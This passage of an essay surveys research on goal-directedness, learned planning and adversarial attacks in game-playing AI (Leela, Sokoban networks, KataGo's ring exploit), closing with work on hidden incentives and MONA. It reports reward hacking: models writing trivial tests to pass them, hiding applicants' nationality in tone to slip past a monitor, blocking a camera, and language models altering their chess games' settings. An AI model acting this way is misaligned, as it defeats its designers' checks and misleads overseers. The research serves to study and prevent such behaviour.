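*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tried to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. It compared how likely a policy is to come from each of two procedures. One draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the other draws a policy at random. In 10,000 small random decision problems, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made for a reward did this less often. But this clue would miss a player whose goal was to stay where it is.

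### Goals that the moves leave open

In tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered as before, suppose X holds 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn. Playing 3 wins. Playing 6 blocks O and leads to a draw against good play, and any other move lets O win on the next turn. A player that wants to win plays 3, but one that only wants to avoid losing has no reason to prefer 3 to 6, so an observer might expect it to play each with probability 1/2. Each time the player makes the winning move in such a position, the odds that it wants to win, rather than only to avoid losing, double. After ten such moves, they have grown by a factor of 1,024.

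But a player that wants to fill the top row also plays 3, so an observer can't tell whether the player wants that or wants to win, no matter how many times they see the same position. The observer has to find a position where the two goals require different moves, such as the same arrangement turned on its side.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that if a move affects the result only through the board it produces, then some goal about that board predicts the move at least as well as any goal about the result. We therefore can't tell from ordinary games whether a player's goal is to win or to reach the boards from which it would win. The two goals could lead to different moves if somebody changed which boards win.

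If every move is certain to lose, an observer can't tell from the moves whether a player is trying to win. All policies achieve the same result, so maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for winning is zero, and a player trying to win may make the same moves as one trying to lose. But real opponents make mistakes, so a player in a lost position can set a trap. An observer who knows how often this opponent falls for traps could still detect that the player is trying to win.

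A program that searches to the end of every tic-tac-toe game and a memorised table that lists the same moves have the same policy. They get the same MEG and the same result from Orseau and colleagues' method, because both calculations use only what the player observes and does. From the intentional stance this is not an error, since the goal predicts both players equally well. It is a problem only for someone who thinks an agent must do more than look up an answer.

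Conversely, a beginner may badly want to win but have no idea which of three moves wins. If the beginner picks evenly among them, MEG is zero. In CliffWorld, the best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, while one that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because maximum-entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random action near a cliff can be a very serious mistake.

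Orseau and colleagues allow for a beginner's ignorance by letting the player have an imperfect model of its environment and assuming that it chooses well given what it believes. This is fairer to beginners, but it also makes it easier to find some combination of goal and beliefs that fits any set of moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal its goals more reliably than watching it play.

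### Look-ahead in Leela's network

The chess engine Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and asked whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and without search it reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

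Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

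They tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square into a run on the original puzzle, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. Patching the square where the third move would land had a large effect in the middle layers, enough on average to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the altered square and the first move's destination.

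A second experiment tested an *attention head*, a part of the network that moves information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the single number that controls this transfer to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

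They also trained a *probe*, a simple program for reading a fact from a network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was only 15% accurate, so most of the information came from what Leela's network had learned.

These results concern puzzles that Jenner and colleagues chose as likely to require look-ahead. The results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares different lines of play.

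Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighed the two lines against each other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was only weakly readable. The same attention head carried information from both the third and fifth moves, so the network seems to have learned a mechanism it can reuse at different distances. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

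A network can also find the right move in an intermediate layer and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed activations from Leela's intermediate layers through its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and interventions on the look-ahead mechanism still affected the correct move.

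The solutions were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that its late layers had learned to generally prefer safe chess, which is sensible in most games but overrode the look-ahead in these puzzles. To test this, they altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

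That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, on a general set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so part of the improvement may have come from making the network more aggressive everywhere. But in 97% of the overridden puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the correct move than for the one it played, which is hard to explain if the network had failed to find the solution.

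An observer who took the intentional stance towards this network would wrongly predict that it plays the checkmate. Knowledge of its late layers would give a better prediction. But with enough search, the complete engine recovers these solutions, so assuming a goal of winning predicts the engine's moves better than the network's.

### Plans in networks that push boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned to play through reinforcement learning, with no search procedure or model of the rules. Unlike Leela's network, they keep some of their activations from one turn to the next.

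Researchers first suspected planning because of how these networks behaved. One network solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first position ten times before moving, as though it used the extra time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers used a probe to find the network's representation of the direction each box would go, then changed that representation. The network's moves often changed to match. If they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network passed a three-step test for planning: find concepts that would be useful for planning, watch plans form from them, and check that altering a plan alters what the network does.

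Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each the size of the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction, perhaps many turns later. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that held parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier turns, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered the solve rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen planning channels. By changing the channels for box movements, they made the network take a different action that they had chosen in 86.3% of cases.

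They also worked out much of how the plan forms:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two paths for the same box remain, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

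The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Using this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the step that extends paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. A description that lets people make such a change and predict its effect probably captures something real about the mechanism. The researchers also found the same main components in four other networks that they trained separately.

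### What an internal plan adds to the moves

The lookup table and the search program for tic-tac-toe make the same moves, but only the program represents future moves, in a form that somebody could alter. An observer cannot detect this difference from the moves alone. Intervening on the Sokoban network can show that it represents future moves, because changing its plan changes what it does next.

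Looking inside a network can also correct a goal inferred from its moves. The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter path's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one. The numbers in its planning channels do not represent a path's length. An observer who knew only the network's moves and that it lost 0.1 points of reward per step in training would naturally infer that it values short paths.

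They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and that what it values differs slightly from what its training rewarded. The first claim is well supported if "pursues a goal" means that the network builds a plan, discards parts that don't work and acts on the rest, but less clearly supported on stricter definitions. The plan doesn't show that reaching the targets matters to the network in any further sense, and Barandiaran and colleagues would still regard reaching them as a standard that the designers chose.

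A network can plan without a move loop, since Leela's network looked ahead in separate puzzles. The Sokoban network has a move loop, and it carries its plan from turn to turn, revising it as the board changes.

The Sokoban network's parameters also encode the rule that a push moves a box one square. If somebody changed that rule, a frozen copy would presumably keep planning by the old one, as a frozen MuZero would. It would still have a plan, but it would fail the test of whether a player adapts.

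## When an opponent chooses what the program sees next

The opponent's replies help determine which positions a program receives, so an opponent who knows which positions the program handles badly can steer the game towards them without changing the rules. A program that imitates recorded games drifts into unfamiliar positions through its own errors, whereas here the opponent leads it there deliberately.

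The probability of reaching a position by a given route is

P(route) = (product of the program's probabilities for its own moves) × (product of the opponent's probabilities for theirs).

In self-play, the program determines both factors, but in a match, the opponent determines the second and can raise it to 1 by always choosing the moves that lead to that position.

### How self-play leaves positions almost unvisited

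In this invented game, White chooses between an ordinary opening, which gives both sides an equal chance, and a side path. On the side path, Black should defend but may be tempted to play elsewhere. If Black plays elsewhere, White can win by making ten correct moves in a row.

```
White -- ordinary opening -- even game
      \- side path -- Black defends -- Black wins
                   \- Black plays elsewhere -- ten correct moves -- White wins

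\- any slip -- Black wins
```

Suppose a program trains on this game by playing both sides. As White, it takes the side path once in 1,000 games. As Black, it then wrongly plays elsewhere nine times in ten. White finds each of the ten correct moves with probability 1/2, so it finds them all once in 1,024 attempts. In a million training games, White takes the side path about 1,000 times, Black plays elsewhere in about 900 of those games, and White wins about one of the 900.

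| | Self-play | Opponent who knows the ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Games that take the side path | 0.1% | 100% |
| White's wins on the side path | 0.09% | 90% |
| White's average result there (win = 1, loss = −1) | −0.998 | +0.8 |

The network learns that the side path is hopeless for White, which is true when two copies of the program play each other. The copy playing White therefore avoids it, and the copy playing Black almost never loses by playing elsewhere. Both copies share the mistaken estimate, so neither corrects it.

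Go has provided the best-documented evidence against the expectation that strong programs would be free of such gaps. Many people expected this because, in self-play, one copy of the program should find any weakness that is easy to exploit, and the other should learn to prevent the exploit. In idealised versions of self-play, the policies provably approach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) still states the expectation that extensive self-play will explore games like Go and chess sufficiently, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

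### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker began with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search assumes that the opponent will reply as the program itself would. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its parameters. An untrained player would have lost every game to the strongest KataGo, so training started against an early, weak version. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later to one with more search.

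Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, and won 99.9% of their games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost every game. But a new attacker, trained against the protected program, found a different weakness.

| KataGo's search (simulations per move) | Games | New attacker's wins |
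|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it runs more than about 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

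The attacker was a weak player. It ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It had learned what works against KataGo and little else. Its opening moves were typically so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker still beats KataGo, which beats professionals, even though amateurs beat the attacker.

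### The ring that KataGo fails to save

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a *cyclic group*, a large group that loops round and joins up with itself, with some of the attacker's stones inside. It then surrounds the ring from outside. This simplified diagram shows the end of such a fight, with KataGo as X and the attacker as O:

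```
. O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X O
O X O O O . X O
O X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O .
```

The ring and the stones inside it share a single empty point. X can play there to capture the seven inner stones and save the ring, but if O plays there first, it captures the whole ring. In real games the ring is usually larger and KataGo has to act several moves earlier, but it can often defend just as simply, by capturing the stones inside. Wang and colleagues judged that even someone with a few months' experience might find this defence.

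KataGo plays elsewhere, and for most of the game its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game, the attacker set up the inner stones at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The change broke the ring but had almost no effect on the score or on which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the positions in each pair very differently, which is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the network's errors. KataGo's developer, lightvector, had known of the weakness for some time, and recalls in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that it first came to light around 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it. Ring-shaped groups are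 normally very rare, so self-play provides few examples to learn from.

More search helps, but not reliably. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. The search uses the network's estimates to choose which lines to explore, so it can neglect the line that would show those estimates are wrong.

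One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He placed a small group, let the program surround it, encircled the resulting ring and secured the capture before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

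### Three attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. The program then trains on these positions even if neither copy would have chosen moves that lead to them. The resulting program learned to beat the original attacker, but new versions of the cyclic attack still worked. So did an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

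For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth still lost to the attacker trained against it.

The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead. With enough search, it won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness.

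| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
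| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had relatively little training. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, already won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 simulations, so the attacker's extra training only partly explains the defeat.

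Attackers did generally win less often against the defended programs than against the original KataGo, especially when the defender searched more. But the nine rounds also seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version.

Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. But the defended programs did not generalise from one kind of ring to another, even though people hardly notice the differences.

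The transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program has little reason to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, also allows that the cause may be Go itself. Nobody has tested either explanation directly, which would require training an equally strong program without ordinary self-play and then attacking it.

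### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

According to KataGo's website, its main training run was switching to transformers in August 2026, and training was fast and healthy in September. The announcements concern strength and efficiency, so they leave open whether the new networks would withstand an attacker trained against them. Tseng and colleagues' result gives some reason for doubt, but they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

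In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. In the deciding game, he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). This was ordinary Go, with no sign of a ring. Shin did not think the match showed that people had caught up. He had said beforehand that humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

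A month later, another champion, Ke Jie, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes him as saying that chaotic moves draw the program along until it collapses, even if the program starts with nine extra stones. He was talking about AlphaGo, which had beaten him, but the method sounds like the one Pelrine used against KataGo. His remarks suggest that strong players still think the weakness can be exploited, though a livestream is much weaker evidence than a series of recorded games.

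### A different goal or a gap in competence

These defeats could mean that KataGo never had the goal of winning in general. Training rewarded it for beating copies of itself, so it acquired habits that usually win against such opponents. When an opponent plays differently, KataGo keeps the same habits and loses. Without search, the frozen KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the cyclic attacker, whereas a person who wanted to win would presumably have tried something else after the first few losses.

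The other reading is that KataGo aims to win but misjudges certain positions. The network outputs an estimate of its chance of winning separately from its moves, so an observer can see the misjudgement directly instead of inferring it from the moves. The estimate is too high in these positions, and a player that puts its chance of winning at 99% has no urgent reason to defend a group.

Two results suggest that KataGo lost these games because of a gap in competence, not indifference to winning. If it were indifferent, a better evaluation would not change its moves. But in the test with ten lost positions, more search usually led it to a winning move. Training on attack positions also taught it to beat the original attacker, with no change to what the training rewarded.

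Other gaps in KataGo's ability also follow its training data. KataGo's *Extra Networks* reports that the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards with sides of more than 30 points, where a network with months of extra training on large boards almost always beats them. On 9-by-9 boards, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* became much stronger than the main networks after further training on games that began from many different positions. If KataGo wants to win on a 19-line board, its poor play on a 35-line board seems a weak reason to conclude that it doesn't want to win there.

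The first reading is still partly right. The network's value output predicts the result of a game between two copies of the program, because it learned from such games. In the invented game, −0.998 was the correct value for self-play but badly wrong against the informed opponent. The search looks for moves that do well according to these values. "KataGo tries to win" is a good description of this, as long as it isn't taken to mean that KataGo will find whatever move wins against its actual opponent.

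### What an average record leaves out

A program's average record depends on who its opponents were. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against anyone who uses a certain attack. If the attack turns up in one game in 10,000, its overall record is

0.9999 × 99% + 0.0001 × 3% = 98.99%.

The attack has lowered the program's average win rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But an opponent who learns the attack can use it in every game, and the program then wins only 3% of them. In a series of separate puzzles, by contrast, a program's weakness would not make the difficult type of puzzle more common.

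KataGo's ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. According to the project's website, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and the games use a variety of networks to avoid circular results like those in rock-paper-scissors. But if all the networks misjudge rings and none tries to build one, the weakness will hardly affect the ratings. The ratings can still be a good guide to how the program will do against an opponent who plays normal Go.

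Tseng and colleagues propose measures of how a program does in the worst case. They call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some decisions at any point in its games. None of the Go programs they tested is human-robust, because an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and how quickly the program's results improve when it searches more.

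*GARIP* (2026) applies a similar test to programs for smaller games. After self-play, the researchers freeze the policy, train a new opponent against it and record how often that opponent wins. The best training method varied from game to game. Methods that limit how far each update moves the policy generally made it harder to exploit, but plain self-play did best in one game on a 3-by-4 board.

An attacker that fails may have missed a weakness that another attacker can exploit. The version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence lost just 4% of its games to the separately trained attacker when it used 4,096 simulations per move. With the same amount of search, it lost 59% to the last attacker in the series.

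## Limiting a player by cutting or shortening its loop

An attacker can beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions that it evaluates incorrectly. Restraining a program, for instance by forbidding certain moves, is a different problem, because the feedback that lets the program cope with an opponent also lets it cope with interference. It will often reach the same result by another route.

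A thermostat makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a heater warms a room by 9 degrees for every degree that the room is below 20. If the room would be at 10 degrees without heating, its temperature T settles where

T = 10 + 9 × (20 − T),

which gives 19 degrees. Then somebody opens a window, and without heating the room would now be at 1 degree. The same calculation gives 18.1 degrees, so the window has cooled the room by 0.9 degrees instead of 9. In general, a controller that responds with strength K divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + K. A heater that always adds 9 degrees, whatever the temperature, would let the room cool by the full 9. The thermostat doesn't need any information about windows, because it responds to the temperature and the window changes the temperature.

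### A forbidden checkmate

A chess program corrects for interference by choosing another move. In this position, White has a king (K) and a rook (R) against Black's lone king (k), and it is White's turn:

```
8  k . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . K . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

The rook can checkmate at once by moving to h8, where it attacks the whole top row while White's king guards a7 and b7. If the software that runs the game forbids this move, a program that looks a few moves ahead finds another checkmate. It finds a third if the software keeps the rook off the top row altogether.

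| What the software forbids | What the program plays | White moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rook to h8, checkmate | 1 |
| Rook to h8 | Rook to g1, Black's king to b8, rook to g8, checkmate | 2 |
| Any rook move to the top row | King to c7, Black's king to a7, rook to a1, checkmate | 2 |

Black has only one legal reply in each of the longer lines, so the checkmate is certain. If a win counts as 1 however long it takes, the bans don't reduce the program's score. If each move lowers the value of a win by 1%, the bans reduce the score by about 0.01.

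An open-loop player with the list "rook to g1, rook to g8" also wins from this position if nobody interferes. But if the software forbids the first move, the rest of the list is useless, because a rook can't go from h1 to g8.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, describes the same difficulty with penalties. If designers penalise the option a system rates highest, its next choice may be the most similar option that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly to begin with, so options that share most of its features are likely to score highly too.

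Bans sometimes work. A ban sets a player back by the difference in value between its best move and its best permitted move, which can lose it the game if the ban rules out the only move that avoids checkmate. But a stronger player is better at finding the remaining alternatives, and the person who writes the bans has to think of those alternatives first.

None of this requires a program to aim to resist people. AlphaZero's search could treat a forbidden move like an illegal one. Its moves also can't remove the ban, whereas the language models could act to change the setting of their chess games, and did.

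Designers can weaken the loop instead of forbidding particular moves. They can do this in training by changing which effects of a move count in its favour.

### Training without credit for later inputs

In AlphaGo Zero's training, an early move gets credit for everything that follows. This suits Go, where a good move is one that leads to good positions, but it can be a problem elsewhere. For example, a program that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can raise its score either by learning to predict its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

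Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system takes the second way. An incentive is *hidden*, in their terms, if a behaviour would improve the system's results but the system doesn't learn it. They built a small game to test for this, in which a player faces its own previous move in a prisoner's dilemma. Its reward on each turn is:

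| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present turn's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next turn's by 1. If training weights the next turn's reward by γ, cooperating earns more total weighted reward only when γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so training should ignore the next turn and the player should defect. A player that cooperates more often than it defects fails the test, because it is giving up present reward to improve its own later inputs.

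Players that learned in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, many of the players cooperated and so failed. The loop compares the learners' rewards on the last turn before each replacement, when a learner that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −1/2. The cooperators therefore survive, although each learner's training still doesn't account for the future. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

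Even without an outer loop, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, producing players that cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action. A player that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would earn more on any given turn.

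The researchers found the same pattern in a pure predictor. It had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but reduces later error by more if the other number varies enough. Predictors trained the ordinary way did not learn to do this, while those trained with population-based training often did.

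As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner in that copy. This reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level, except in one setting with small populations and constant replacement, where cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made the program accurate sooner but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumed that showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, so its results are evidence about how a learner uses such influence, but not about how much influence real recommenders have.

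Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) suggests why ordinary training of a predictor tends to hide these incentives. Suppose a network could make question 2 easier by giving a slightly worse answer to question 1. Training on question 1 weakens whatever part of the network produced the worse answer. Training on question 2 strengthens whatever part produced the good answer there, which may not be the part that made the question easier. Demski calls the result *partial agency* because training improves the system's results through the quality of each answer but ignores how an answer affects later questions.

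Demski presents this as a rough intuition and says it could fail if the network has developed a planner that handles both questions. The planner then receives both the penalty and the benefit, and training may strengthen it. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop has a similar effect because it copies or discards whole learners, keeping the part that manipulates together with the part that benefits.

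In the comments, Wei Dai also objected that a capable enough network might learn the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its loss, and then change that number directly instead of improving its answer. It could do this while answering a single question, so taking away credit for later questions wouldn't prevent it. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because a goal about a computer's memory is complicated and training tends to produce simpler ones.

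### MONA and the limits of one-step training

A chess program that got credit only for what it captured on the present move would take every undefended pawn and walk into every trap. Training that ignores later effects therefore needs some other source of foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get it from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy at step i to increase

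rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ,

where each r is a reward and γ is the weight of later steps. MONA instead increases

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In chess, the overseer could be a coach who rates each move as soon as the program plays it, in training that never uses the result of the game. The program would learn to sacrifice a rook only if the coach could see the point of the sacrifice.

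MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want, through steps that work only in combination. For example, one step might undermine the designers' check on the next. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both and changing only how many earlier steps got credit for each reward.

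In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method had produced a model that repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary model on the tests the models wrote for themselves, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

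The second task was to judge invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, under the eye of a monitor that penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the correct answers to agree with nationality every time and with the applicant's finances 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

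0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA's score was close to this limit, and the ordinary method's was above it, although the monitor penalised almost nothing in either. The model trained with the ordinary method had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, which was gloomier for English applicants than for Welsh ones with the same finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's decisions became much worse, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

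The third task used a small grid, usually 4 by 4, with two boxes and a hole. The player earned 1 point for each box pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the designers expected one box per game. But a player could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box adds 1 point, and the steps in a game lose at most 0.5, so the trick always raises the score. With perfect approval, a player trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, while players trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected a player that already used the trick in every game.

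The approval must not depend on what the action leads to. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. Hidden hints of nationality reappeared in the summaries, because they led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

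Another drawback is that the player misses good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move. A player trained with MONA can still do more than copy its overseer, however. They prove that if the approval is the result an expert would expect after the move, the trained player does at least as well as the expert, because on every turn it picks the move that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

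The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for present systems, because people can usually detect and fix their reward hacks. Go's rules define winning exactly, so training on the result doesn't invite such hacks, and a move like AlphaGo's would be lost without any benefit in return. MONA makes more sense where designers trust an overseer's judgement of a step more than they trust the final score.

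MONA does not change the move loop. A player trained this way still receives the changed board and responds to it, so if somebody forbade one checkmate, it would look for another, provided its coach had taught it to value checkmate. MONA's guarantee also covers only incentives, so a myopically trained player can still stumble on a long-term hack whose first step happens to look good. A slightly longer horizon can also change behaviour a great deal. In one of the researchers' examples, a player that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

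### Advice from a program, moves by a person

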